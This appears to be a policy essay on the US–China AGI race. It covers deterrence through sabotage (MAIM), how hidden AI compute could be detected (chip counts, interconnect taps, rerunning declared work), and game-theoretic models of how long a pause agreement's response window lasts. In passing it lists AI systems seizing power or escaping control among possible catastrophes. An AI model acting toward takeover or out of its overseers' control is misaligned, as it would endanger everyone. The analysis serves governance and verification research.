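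Bessent thinks some agreements are possible despite the competition. He said the rivalry would not affect the two presidents' agreement that people should always take part in military decisions made by "SI" (super intelligence, the administration's term for all AI).

The administration protects its lead partly by restricting chips. The most advanced chip China can buy under license is Nvidia's second-tier H200. The Commerce Department tightened its rules again on November 16, including those on computing power that Chinese customers rent abroad. Bessent thinks China's efforts to build its own chips are probably many years behind. The U.S. lead in models is only months, and theft or distillation could shorten it. To stay clearly ahead, the United States would have to use its advantage in chips to build a much larger lead in AI.

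### Would faster development be safer?

The political scientist Sarah Kreps defends speed for a different reason in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). She argues that rivals are most likely to misjudge each other while nobody knows how close anyone is to AGI, so a slower approach gives them more time to start a war by mistake. She compares this uncertain period to the years from 1945 to 1962, when American and Soviet leaders knew little about each other's capabilities and intentions and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

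Kreps expects AGI to reduce the uncertainty because it could simulate how sanctions or a blockade would affect each country and how the other side might interpret them. If rival governments ran similar simulations, they might come to have similar expectations despite their different aims. Kreps admits that AGIs could also reinforce leaders' existing mistaken beliefs, and wants armed forces to test the systems early and agree on what to do when one fails.

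This fits poorly with a policy of staying ahead in secret. Kreps assumes that governments can observe things like test results and the size of training runs, and wants them to treat AGI as shared infrastructure rather than a secret weapon. Wildeford and Delaney's alternative would hide the information Kreps wants rivals to see. Kreps also assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away. If it is only a few years away, the uncertain period will be short in any case, and rushing would use up scarce time for safety work. The uncertainty would also continue after AGI, because its holders would then wonder who was closest to superintelligence.

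Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, argues in the same volume that speed is the danger. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have safety policies that allow them to relax their safeguards if competitors do. In 2023, companies sometimes held models back for many months, but by 2025 they typically gave outsiders a few days to a few weeks to test a new model. Brundage attributes this change partly to better testing procedures and partly to competition. A national lead would not remove this competitive pressure, because the leading country's own companies would still compete with each other.

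### The case against racing, premise by premise

The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing is a mistake even for a country that cares only about itself and expects to win. They define a race as an effort aimed mainly at reaching AGI first, and examine four assumptions behind it.

They accept that AGI may be feasible soon. They are less sure that it would let its owner dominate everyone else, because that may depend on the size of the lead. On some scale of ability, an AI at level 30 might defeat one at level 15, but not one at level 29. Rivals could also steal the leader's model or attack its data centers before the gap grew that large. James Fearon, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that even AGI could guarantee a disarming strike on a nuclear power. Nobody could rehearse such an attack under real conditions, and the defender could use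 decoys or other ways of delivering its weapons.

Recursive self-improvement might turn a small lead into a huge one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that progress that fast would also make it more likely that nobody stayed in control. A government that lost control of its AI would not dominate anyone. This reply weakens as the risk of losing control falls, so it will not persuade someone who thinks the first AGIs will reliably follow orders.

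On the third assumption, the authors agree that it matters greatly who gains a decisive advantage, but they deny that winning would make a country safe. They list five catastrophes: AIs seizing power, misuse by the people in charge, preventive war, a cascade of social breakdowns, and a gradual transfer of power to machines. Solving alignment would directly prevent only the first. The race might also make existing conflicts more dangerous. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that the race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to become a war.

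They also question whether faster AI development helps safety research. If AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each generation before a stronger one replaces it. Tests that reveal a dangerous model are of little use if the developer would lose too much by stopping, and legislation and diplomacy cannot speed up to match.

The remaining assumption is that the rival is racing too. In mid-2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum saw little government investment in frontier AI and no good evidence that China was in a race to AGI. In early 2026, Mazarr similarly reported that most Chinese experts expected a gradual competition in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. An American sprint to AGI could change their minds. In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's ranking of the outcomes, each country does best to hold back as long as it expects the other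 to do the same.

The paper takes no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race. It treats this case as unrealistic, but supporters of a lead fear it most. The paper's argument is also stronger against a reckless sprint than against a cautious leader who wants a few spare months for safety. Such a leader would still have to convince China that it would not use those months to become dominant.

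### Should AI projects be easy to attack?

Mazarr rejects both MAIM and an all-out race. Mazarr argues that superintelligence will probably emerge through many small steps, and much sooner in some fields than in others, so there may be no single moment when one country can dominate the rest. In that case, the United States and China could formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would keep up with the other's technology, watch it closely, and prepare its society for accidents and attacks. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), Frelinger and Mueller likewise propose making the AI industry resilient enough to discourage attacks.

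Mazarr wants the United States to disperse, hide and harden its AI infrastructure. Hendrycks and Khoja think these steps could be a serious provocation, because projects that nobody can see or stop would frighten rivals into attacking early. Mazarr thinks peace lasted in the Cold War because neither side could disarm the other with a first strike, and that MAIM reverses this lesson by making first strikes routine.

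Which of them is right depends largely on how suddenly AI can improve. If progress is gradual, one country's protected data center gives its rival little reason to panic. But if an AGI could become a superintelligence within months, a rival that could not inspect the data center might decide it had to strike at once. Since nobody knows which will happen, data centers that are well defended but open to inspection would be safer than hidden ones, though neither government could achieve that alone.

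### From threats to agreements

Each of these strategies requires much of the same information as a treaty. A government that relies on sabotage has to know when a rival is automating its research, and one that relies on a lead has to know that it is still ahead, even of models the rival keeps secret. Mazarr wants intelligence on other countries' AI to become more important than reports on their armed forces. A treaty at least lets governments ask for such information openly, through inspections.

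MAIM could also lead to a treaty. Hendrycks and Khoja say its simplest forms need no new agreements, but its more stable forms include verification and enforcement. They doubt that wary rivals would accept a voluntary halt without a way to detect and stop violations. On this view, fear of sabotage gives governments a reason to build the inspection system that a treaty would need.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also think that deterrence could provide extra time and that cooperation could make better use of it, but they are undecided about whether governments should pursue deterrence at all. The extra time would be limited, because better chips and algorithms would eventually let developers advance without huge data centers. Threats could also create so much hostility that cooperation became impossible.

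A government that expected sabotage even after it had opened its data centers and accepted a limit would do better to hide its work and continue. The threat of attack therefore has to come with something like Mazarr's promise, a credible commitment to leave alone any project that stays within the limit.

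## Whether secret AI development could be detected

A promise to leave law-abiding AI projects alone means little unless others can tell which projects are law-abiding. Inspectors would have to find out where a country's AI chips are, what they are computing, and whether important research is happening elsewhere. They could start counting chips almost at once if governments let them in. Checking what the chips compute requires equipment that engineers are still developing. Research is the hardest to check, because developing a better algorithm may not require any building or machine that an inspector could find.

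Two studies cover the methods in detail, and both assume that the cheater is a rich and skillful government. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), written for MIRI, stresses that physical access can often replace technology that does not exist yet. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent sources of evidence: security features inside chips, taps on the connections between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews, and national intelligence. Each should eventually be able to verify compliance by itself, so a government that defeated one would still have to evade the other five. These methods cover only projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months, not small laboratories.

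### Counting the chips

Scher and Thiergart would track chips instead of searching for secret data centers. A hidden data center may be hard to spot, and developers are getting better at training one model across several sites, so the total number of chips matters more than the size of any building. Inspectors would record where every chip is on a starting date and then make sure it stays monitored.

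The simplest way to detect secret AI development is to visit data centers, count the chips and install cameras. This requires permission but no new technology. Chips could also report their own location. A chip would respond to signals from servers around the world, and the delay in each response would show roughly how far the chip was from that server. A government might prefer this because inspectors would not have to enter the building and might learn only the chips' general location. But it would require new chips or an added processor, with better protection against tampering than chips have now.

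The scale of frontier AI development makes it easier for inspectors to detect. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that the largest system in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 chips and needed 300 megawatts, as much power as 250,000 households use. According to Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo thinks that about 99 percent of the compute that matters for AI is in data centers large enough for governments to declare and inspect.

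Without inspections, governments know much less. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought chips with the computing power of between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100s into China through 2025. Indictments and press investigations account for the equivalent of nearly 300,000 H100s. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* urged Washington to monitor cloud companies and their customers more closely because its estimate of China's total compute spanned such a wide range. The think tank IFP wants intelligence agencies to develop ways of monitoring AI compute that don't require a foreign government's consent.

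### Checking what the chips are doing

Once inspectors know how many chips a data center has, they can audit its computing time. The operator records every job, and inspectors check that the record is true and accounts for nearly all the available chip-hours. The data center passes if the unaccounted hours are too few for a forbidden training run.

The larger a data center is, the more precisely its operator needs to account for how its chips are used. Suppose 10,000 chips run for 30 days, which makes 7.2 million chip-hours, and the operator can account for 7 million of them. If each chip performs 10^15 operations per second, the missing hours could hold about 7 × 10^23 operations. That is below the 10^24 operations at which MIRI's draft agreement prohibits training, but at the same rate the missing hours would pass that threshold in about six weeks. At a site with 200,000 chips and the same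 share of hours missing, it would take about two days.

Inspectors could test the record by choosing samples of the declared work and rerunning them. If the results match, the operator probably told the truth about those samples. Both governments would have to trust the computers that rerun the work, and Scher and Thiergart say such a shared facility would be hard to build. Two honest runs of the same model can also give slightly different results, so engineers have to control that variation before inspectors can treat a mismatch as evidence of a false record.

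Devices attached to the hardware could fill the gaps between samples. Taps would record the data passing between chips, and power meters would help show whether the declared jobs account for how heavily the machines were used. In a more ambitious design, a secure processor beside each AI chip would compare the chip's memory with the declared job. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and add it to existing chips.

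Inspectors could also restrict the connections between chips instead of monitoring the chips, allowing fast connections within a group of, say, 128 chips but only very slow ones to the outside. The group could still run models that answer users' questions in text, but it could not efficiently join a large training run. This would require only small changes to existing technology, and inspectors would never have to see any code.

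| Method | Readiness |
|---|---|
| Visits, chip counts and cameras | Usable now, with access |
| Security features inside chips | Some versions are common, but not yet secure enough against a hostile government |
| Taps on connections between chips | In pilot tests; stronger versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and re-running of samples | Needs research and computers that both sides trust |
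| Whistleblowers and interviews | Usable now, with uncertain results |
| National intelligence | Usable now, but outsiders find the evidence hard to confirm |

Estimates of how long the missing pieces would take to develop range from one year to several. Scher and Thiergart expected most methods to need years of development. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that a serious effort could make AI work in data centers verifiable within a few years, while Astral Codex Ten estimates one to two years for the equipment in Plan A. Kokotajlo estimates that the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion and that each new data center would cost 0.1 to 1 percent more, so money is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

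Engineers have begun to test parts of this. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the firm's pilot, which combines network taps with re-running on a rack of Nvidia H200s. Another company, Lucid Computing, has fitted racks of H100 servers with monitoring devices and lets a government-funded team attack them. That team controls the test plan and publishes the failures too. These trials can show whether a device works on a rack, but not whether it would work in a rival's data center with 200,000 chips.

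Like the controls in MIRI's draft, most of these checks are designed to detect large training runs. They could miss a finished AGI doing research on the slowly connected chips that inspectors have approved for answering questions. Scher and Thiergart consider monitoring running models critical to many agreements but difficult, because inspectors have to know about every copy. Their most promising suggestion is to keep a model's weights inside one data center with strong security and to monitor that data center closely.

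### What people and spies can add

A whistleblower could reveal a violation that every device had missed, and this requires no new technology. Interviews might expose inconsistencies between colleagues' accounts. Baker and colleagues consider both methods ready for use, but their effectiveness depends on how many people know the secret, how loyal those people are, and how well they lie. Better lie detectors might help, though a government could also use them against its own citizens.

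Intelligence agencies can look for violations without the other side's permission. Their findings are harder to use in public because a third country cannot easily check them.

A secret project that used AGIs would need fewer people, so it would have fewer potential informants. Scher and Thiergart suggest designing AIs that refuse to violate international agreements. In 2024 they thought this was probably feasible for the AIs of the time after a few years of work, but might be extremely difficult for much more capable ones. Each government would also have to accept that its AGI would refuse orders to violate such agreements, and then prove to its rival that every copy would refuse them.

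### Where the 98.5 percent comes from

Plan A estimates that governments could locate about 98.5 percent of existing AI chips. Most are in data centers that are the size of small cities and use the output of whole power plants. Investigators would trace others through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. The chips they missed would mainly be ones that a government hid on purpose.

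To estimate that remainder, the authors modeled a competent Chinese effort that began a year before the deal. They give an 80 percent chance that it could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute without leaving the United States unambiguous evidence. The 98.5 percent figure is therefore near the pessimistic end of their range. It comes from a model, and members of the team had different intuitions about it.

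The number of chips in 1.5 percent depends on which country's total is used. Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents was about a third of China's compute, which implies a Chinese total of about two million. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* projected 4.6 million AI chips in China and 14.3 million in the United States by the end of 2025, counting every chip equally regardless of performance.

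| Stock at the end of 2025 | 1.5 percent of it |
|---|---|
| China, about 2 million H100-equivalents | 30,000 H100-equivalents |
| China, 4.6 million chips | 69,000 chips |
| United States, 14.3 million chips | 215,000 chips |
| Both countries, 18.9 million chips | 284,000 chips |

Astral Codex Ten applies the 98.5 percent to each country's own chips, but the paper's range is a share of the world's compute, which favors a country that cheats. By CSIS's count, China has at most a quarter of the world's AI chips, so 1.4 percent of the world total would be at least about 6 percent of China's stock.

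Even 30,000 H100s, the smallest figure in the table, could perform 10^24 operations in about nine hours at the speed assumed above. That would be a serious violation under MIRI's draft. Under Plan A, which lets legal projects grow far larger, the same chips would be a small fraction of what everyone else had. If they used as much power per chip as Colossus, they would draw roughly 45 megawatts, enough for some 37,000 households.

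Epoch AI's smuggling estimates are also a reason to be cautious about the 98.5 percent figure. The low and high estimates differ by 1.3 million H100-equivalents, more than 40 times the 30,000 that inspectors are assumed to miss. Inspections should narrow that gap, since many of the smuggled chips presumably run in ordinary data centers that a Chinese government keeping the deal would declare. Until inspectors have visited those data centers, though, nobody can check whether 1.5 percent is the right share to assume they will miss.

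### Why the hidden chips might need a decade

Plan A estimates that a secret project using the missing chips would take more than a decade to build an AI that could decide a conflict, mainly because progress depends heavily on compute. In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, about half of them used for AI research. In one version, a secret project has 500,000. Even a well-prepared project would have about a thirtieth of the compute that the leading companies had before the deal. It could not easily buy more chips, and monitoring would make it hard to use the legal AIs for its research.

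Detection should also improve with time. The authors estimate about a 10 percent chance that a secret project reaches the level of top human experts unnoticed before 2040, and around a 50 percent chance that the deal itself collapses or badly weakens by then.

These estimates assume that the deal begins about a year before AIs can take over the programming in AI research. The authors expect secret projects to be much more worrying if the deal begins later, and a world that already has AGIs is past that date. If, for illustration, one H100 could run one copy of an AGI at the speed of a human researcher, the 30,000 hidden chips would do the work of 30,000 researchers who never slept. That is comparable to the number of human researchers whose work MIRI's draft would restrict. A decade of warning could shrink drastically, so inspectors would have to find the chips much sooner.

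A hidden stock of chips matters more if everyone else has given up theirs. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, a commenter proposed dismantling the factories and machines that make advanced chips, so that a race could not restart for 10 to 20 years. The project replied that 100,000 hidden chips would give little advantage under Plan A, but might give a large one in a world without a chip industry. By 2040, the chips' owners might have made their algorithms ten or a hundred times more efficient and be only a few years from automating AI research.

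The commenter was less worried, and thought that spies would have a better than 70 percent chance of finding such a project, that most of its chips would probably fail after about five years, and that its AI would have to build robots and factories that everyone could see. The last point is persuasive for a project that aims at conquest with drones, but less so for one that attacks through computer networks, since such an attack might not need any visible construction.

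### When the same chips can do more

Better algorithms let a secret developer build more capable AI with the same number of hidden chips. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates, from models released between 2012 and 2023, that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. At that rate, the compute needed falls by a factor of almost three each year, which is also the rate MIRI's draft assumes.

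If a project has 1/*g* of the compute that a certain AI once required, and the requirement falls by a factor of *r* each year, the project has enough after

*t* = ln *g* / ln *r* years.

At the measured rate, a project with a thirtieth of the leaders' former compute would need a little over three years to reach the level the leaders had already reached. The plausible range is two to almost six years. Plan A's estimate of a decade is longer, partly because it covers the whole way to a decisive AI.

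The measured rate comes from years when researchers published freely and could use more chips each year. A secret project under a limit would have less of both advantages. Another participant in the discussion of Plan A claimed that about 90 percent of progress in algorithms depends on large amounts of compute. If so, a small hidden project would make few of the important discoveries itself. It could still benefit from leaked ideas, which is another reason for Plan A to restrain algorithms more than chips. In a world with AGIs, the cheat's own machines might also improve algorithms much faster than the historical rate.

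Limits on algorithms are also harder to police than limits on chips. The commenter who wanted to dismantle the chip industry imagined an Indian company that publishes a paper about training data but leaves out some details. Academics tell the American regulator that the company's model seems smarter, although its test scores have hardly changed. The regulator has 200 employees and many other complaints to handle. By the time it gets an answer from India, several companies have copied the method, and nobody has hidden a chip or clearly broken a rule. The commenter concluded that governments can control chips and factories much more competently than ideas, and expected regulation of research to slow progress by no more than half.

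Scher and Thiergart list algorithmic progress among the core difficulties of verification. As algorithms improve, governments would have to keep lowering the number of chips that triggers an inspection, and each reduction would make more universities and ordinary businesses subject to inspection.

### Inspections that reveal too much

Governments may refuse effective inspections even when they intend to keep an agreement. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that this is the main reason such agreements are rare. An agreement needs enough transparency to assure each side that the other is complying. But transparency can also reveal where a country's weapons are, how they work, or how weak the country is, which a rival could exploit in a war. If reassuring one side requires more transparency than the other can safely allow, they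 cannot reach an agreement, even though both would be better off without an arms race.

Coe and Vaynman found this trade-off in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and in the Cold War. Iraq had reason to fear United Nations inspections, since American intelligence used them to spy on Saddam Hussein's government. The United States and the Soviet Union had an easier problem when they froze their numbers of missile launchers in 1972, because satellites could count the launchers without revealing how the missiles worked.

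Inspectors could count AI chips much as arms control inspectors count missile launchers, although a list of data centers would also show an adversary where to strike. Checking what the chips are doing is more intrusive. An inspector who could see a model's code might learn how to build the model, and one who could copy an AGI's weights could run it without having to build it. The leading country has more to lose from such leaks, so the United States might resist the same inspections it would demand of China.

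Engineers are trying to find ways to prove compliance without revealing secrets. Lawfare points to decades of work on privacy-preserving computation, which lets one party learn the result of a calculation without seeing the underlying data. With a zero-knowledge proof, for example, a laboratory might show that a training run stayed under the limit and reveal nothing else about it. Some Nvidia chips have security features that can already run code approved by both sides while hiding the model from the inspectors and the test from the model's owner, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips would withstand an attack by a well-equipped government. An AI that both sides trusted might also examine the secrets and report only whether the rules had been kept.

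*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a design that does not depend on such proofs becoming practical at this scale. Taps copy the traffic between chips into a closed environment, which recomputes some of the work and releases only a report in a pre-agreed format. The inspected side needs the environment to reveal nothing more, and the inspectors need it to report accurately, but neither has to trust any of its digital parts, because repeated calculations are checked against one another and people guard the equipment.

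A report with a fixed format covers only the questions that someone thought to ask. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has had this problem with companies that cooperate voluntarily. A METR employee wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that for a recent risk report, METR had to tie each question to a specific danger beforehand and could not simply ask a company to describe its training in detail. The companies could redact what they shared, and for months only a few people at METR could discuss all of it. More experts joined the discussion once the redactions were finished, and they raised issues that the small group had not considered.

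Plan A avoids most of this by publishing AI research, though not the weights. The METR author thinks such openness would make many rules almost trivial to check, since outsiders could look for themselves. It would also destroy extremely valuable trade secrets and erase much of the United States' lead over China. A government unwilling to accept those losses can still agree to chip counts and narrow reports, but these are poorly suited to finding a new algorithm that nobody thought to ask about.

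## Whether a government would have time to respond to cheating

Evidence of a violation is of little use if it arrives too late to act on. When American officials studied how to verify the planned START treaty in 1989, they asked whether the United States could detect cheating, judge how much it mattered, and take countermeasures in time. Under an agreement to pause AI, the obvious countermeasure is to restart one's own program, which helps only if it happens soon enough. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) calculates how long this response window might be and how much monitoring it would take to deter a breakout. Gan finds that the window shrinks even while both countries keep their word, because their stocks of chips keep growing.

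### Why a six-month lead can last a year

Gan's model has a leading country and a follower. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, which is what it learns from the leader's work. In the simplest version, its own research adds the same amount of progress every month, while diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap. Diffusion slows as the follower catches up because there is less left to learn.

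Suppose the leader stops. If the gap is *G*, own research adds *a* each month, and diffusion closes a share *δ* of the gap each month, then the gap shrinks at the rate *a* + *δG*. The follower catches up after

*T*\* = ln(1 + *u*) / *δ*

months, where *u* is the ratio of diffusion to own research at the moment the leader stops.

For example, suppose the gap is 100 points, diffusion closes 13.3 percent of the remaining gap each month, and the follower's own research adds 3.4 points a month. The follower starts by gaining 16.7 points a month. At that speed it would cover 100 points in six months, which is what a six-month lead means here. But when the gap is down to 50 points, the follower gains only 10 points a month, and near the end it gains little more than the 3.4 points from its own research. Since *u* is 3.9, the formula gives a catch-up time of 12 months.

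Gan takes the six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project, then works backward to the mix of diffusion and independent research that would produce them. The model therefore doesn't establish that China would need a year to catch up. In the full version, where compute grows and better AI speeds up research, diffusion has to supply 81 percent of the follower's initial progress. A follower that relied entirely on its own research would close a six-month lead in about six months. The six-month lead is within the range of recent estimates for China, but the time available to respond depends just as much on how much of China's progress comes from its own research.

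A leader could also slow down instead of stopping. It would stay ahead if it advanced at least as fast as the follower's own research, which in Gan's example takes less than 1 percent of the leader's compute, compared with 50 percent at full speed. But at that pace its lead would shrink until it had almost no time to respond. Better protection of secrets would help more than slowing the growth of the follower's research capacity. Halving the rate of diffusion lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, while halving the growth of research capacity lengthens it to only 13.3.

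### What a government gains by cheating

Now suppose both countries agree to pause. Each can keep its word or secretly resume development, and Gan assigns the same payoffs to both:

| Outcome for one country | Chance of catastrophe | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout: it advances and the rival doesn't respond | 20% | 3.2 |
| Cooperation: both pause | 10% | 2.5 |
| Race: both advance | 40% | 1.0 |
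| Waiting: it pauses while the rival advances | 20% | 0.6 |

To get these numbers, Gan values survival at 1 and strategic control at a further 4. The countries split control equally unless one of them breaks out and takes all of it. Developing AI costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. Cooperation is therefore worth

0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5,

and a breakout is worth

0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2.

Without monitoring, this is a prisoner's dilemma, so both countries advance and end up with 1.0, although they could have had 2.5.

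Monitoring can change this because a government that discovers a breakout in time can restart its own program. Restarting raises its payoff from 0.6 to 1.0, so its threat to restart is believable. The cheating government then gets 1.0 instead of 3.2.

### How much monitoring is enough

Let *m* be the rate at which monitoring would uncover a breakout, in findings per month, and let *w* be the response window in months. The chance that a breakout escapes notice for the whole window is e^(−*mw*). Cheating stops being worthwhile when

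3.2 × e^(−*mw*) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−*mw*)) ≤ 2.5.

This simplifies to e^(−*mw*) ≤ 1.5/2.2, so the monitoring needed is

*m* ≥ ln(2.2/1.5) / *w* = 0.383 / *w*.

A 32 percent chance of detection within the window is enough to make cheating unattractive, because detection lowers the cheat's payoff by 2.2, while a successful breakout gains it only 0.7 over cooperating. With a 12-month window, that chance requires 0.032 findings a month, or one every 31 months on average.

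There is also an upper limit on *m*. Gan assumes that each unit of *m* lowers each country's payoff by 27. A pause is worth 1.5 more than a race, so neither country will accept more than 1.5/27, or about 0.056, findings a month. Together, the two conditions mean that the agreement works only while the window is at least 0.383/(1.5/27), or about 6.9 months.

The window for responding to cheating starts at 12 months and shrinks during the pause. The visible gap between the countries stays the same, but compute doubles every six months. Gan assumes diminishing returns, so research capacity doubles only once a year. A secret project that starts a year into the pause would therefore have twice the capacity to cover the same distance.

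| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Findings needed per month | Value of cooperating, after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.044 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The window for responding to cheating falls to 6.9 months at month 18.9. After that, inspectors could still deter a breakout, but paying for them would leave each country worse off than racing. Plan A's pause would run for five years.

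These figures hold only if a government restarts its program on the day it learns of the breakout. If it restarts a month later, the agreement lasts until month 14.8, and if it restarts two months later, until month 10.9. Each month that officials spend arguing about the evidence shortens the workable pause by about four months.

### What would make the pause last longer

Cheaper monitoring has the largest effect of the remedies Gan considers. If monitoring costs half as much as assumed, a window of less than 3.5 months is enough, and the agreement lasts through month 31.8. Gan's example stops there because the planned pause lasts 36 months, and a breakout that began later would not succeed before the scheduled restart. If monitoring costs twice as much as assumed, the agreement never starts. The price of automated chip checks could therefore matter as well as their accuracy.

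The two governments could also promise to do equal amounts of safety research and let inspectors check. In Gan's simulation, this cuts the risk of catastrophe during and after a 36-month pause by about a third. The same cut to the game's 10 percent risk raises the value of cooperation from 2.5 to 2.6, which makes cheating less tempting and monitoring more worthwhile. The agreement then lasts through month 25.5. The benefit disappears if checking the safety research raises the cost of monitoring by more than 27 percent.

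A cap on compute is the most direct remedy, but Gan doesn't model a treaty that includes one. The paper's results do depend heavily on how fast compute grows. If it doubles every three months instead of six, the agreement fails in month 10.9. Setting the growth of the follower's research capacity to zero in Gan's equations gives a catch-up time of about 15 months, however long the pause lasts.

This strengthens the case for freezing the number of chips, which Tom Davidson leaned toward as an alternative to Plan A's growing stock. But the freeze would also have to cover research on algorithms, as Gan's pause does. If that research kept halving the compute needed for a given level of performance every eight months, as it has in the past, freezing the chips would only slow the loss of response time by about a quarter.

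### Less warning between near equals

A government would have much less time to respond if the follower had as much compute as the leader. If that follower is still six months behind and relies on its own research, it catches up in 4.4 months. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, which is more than either country would pay for. Halving the cost of monitoring would let the agreement start, but by Gan's formula the agreement would last only about five months.

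If the countries are equal in capability too, any secret progress puts the cheating country ahead immediately. Whether an agreement is possible, and how long it lasts, then depends on how large a lead must be to be decisive. If six months of full-speed progress is enough, no agreement is possible at the assumed cost. If it takes 12 months of progress, the agreement lasts until month 12.4, and if it takes 18, until month 22.8.

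Keeping rivals close behind the leader could prevent anyone from overwhelming the rest, as Vitalik Buterin wants, but in Gan's model it also leaves them less time to respond to a breakout. Strong defenses would lengthen that time in the model, because a larger lead would be needed for victory. Powers with similarly strong AGIs would therefore need good defenses before they could rely on a pause.

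The leader might cheat as well. In the main example, Gan assumes that the follower always has 12 months to respond. If growing compute shortens that time too, and 12 months of full-speed progress is decisive, the agreement fails in month 12.4 instead of 18.9. A follower would therefore have good reason to insist on capping the leader's chips.

### How far to trust the dates

Gan says that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control, and that small changes to the inputs move the dates considerably. If the leader would win 55 percent of strategic control in a race instead of half, the follower has less to gain from the pause, and the agreement fails in month 10.8. At 60 percent, it fails in month 2.9. Month 18.9 is therefore an illustration, not a forecast of how long a treaty would last. The direction of the result is more reliable, because in every version Gan tries where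 a window exists at the start, the window is shorter two years later.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026) support the basic point about time with a quite different model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. They study two competing firms and suggest that the results may also apply to the United States and China. Each firm can either race or keep to the pace of safety research, and its rival sees its progress after a fixed delay. At intermediate levels of risk, mutual restraint survives only if the delay is below a certain limit. With a longer delay, a firm that races can gain such a large lead before its rival finds out that the prospect of the rival racing in response no longer deters it.

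In both models, mutual suspicion alone can prevent the good outcome. Even with enough monitoring, a country that expects its rival to race does better to race. Inspections make cooperation possible, but the two governments still have to convince each other that they intend to cooperate. Faster detection can even make cooperation harder to start. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), each firm suspects that the other might never stop. If each firm can detect sooner what the other has done, it loses less by waiting for the other to stop first. At some levels of trust, this eliminates an equilibrium in which both would have stopped at once, though even faster detection restores it. A treaty could avoid the problem by having both sides stop on the same day under inspection.

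Deterrence in Gan's model also offers limited protection. At the minimum level of monitoring, a government that cheated anyway would escape detection for the whole window 68 percent of the time. The agreement holds because a calculating government would not take the risk, but a reckless one, or one that valued control more than its rival realized, might. Reducing the chance of success to 10 percent with a 12-month window would require monitoring that produced 0.19 findings a month, six times the minimum. Governments would pay for that only if the cost per unit fell from 27 to below 8.

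Another weakness of Gan's analysis is that it treats a breakout as decisive as soon as the follower passes the leader's frozen AI. Passing it may not be enough, so the agreement could be safer than it looks. In the example, a follower that cheats from the first day gets ahead after 12 months. The final milestone is an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, and the leader still reaches it first, in month 39.6, even if it does nothing until the pause ends in month 36. The follower falls behind again because it has nobody left to copy, and at the same level of capability its own research is only 13 percent as fast as the leader's. A temporary lead would therefore be decisive only if the follower could use it at once, for example in a cyberattack that disabled the leader's data centers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also question whether a small lead would let anyone dominate. The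 example is less reassuring for near equals, because the leader could not count on overtaking the cheat so quickly.

The threat to restart may also fail because a race is too dangerous. In Gan's game, a race has a 40 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, but in the longer simulation behind it, the chance is 80 percent. At that level, a government that discovered a breakout would rather let its rival win than join the race, so no amount of monitoring could deter the rival. After 6.1 months of safety research during the pause, the risk falls enough to make the threat believable. The agreement can then hold until month 10.4, but the two countries would have to get through the first six months without it.

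Fudenberg and Koh find the opposite when the risk is high, with firms restraining themselves however long detection takes. In their model, getting ahead of safety research is so dangerous that a firm would not do it even if its rival never responded. The models differ mainly in what a cheater fears. Leaders who think their own secret project could destroy them will be afraid to cheat, while leaders who think only an open race is dangerous may gamble that a frightened rival won't respond.

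The pause's own effect on risk is also uncertain. In Gan's simulation, a two-year mutual pause cuts the chance of catastrophe from 80 percent to 7 percent if the first country to finish its AI can prevent the other's AI from causing a disaster. If the second country keeps developing its own AI until it finishes, the pause cuts the chance only from 99 percent to 79 percent.

Gan also leaves out false alarms and the military secrets that inspectors might learn, both of which would make governments less willing to pay for monitoring. In the example, the pause begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering, which is earlier than AGI. Holders that paused later would have better AI researchers to use in secret. In Gan's calibration, the same compute produces research ten times as fast at the final milestone as when the pause begins. But the gap to be closed might also be larger by then,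 so the net effect on the window is unclear.

### What a third holder would change

Gan models only two countries. In a rough extension to three equally strong countries that would divide control among themselves, cooperation is worth 1.9 to each and a race is worth 0.6, while a successful breakout is still worth 3.2. Cheating is more attractive than in the two-country case because the cheater takes control from two rivals instead of one. The chance of detection now has to be 50 percent instead of 32 percent. At the assumed cost of monitoring, the response window would have to be at least 14.4 months. It is only 12 months at the start, so there is no agreement.

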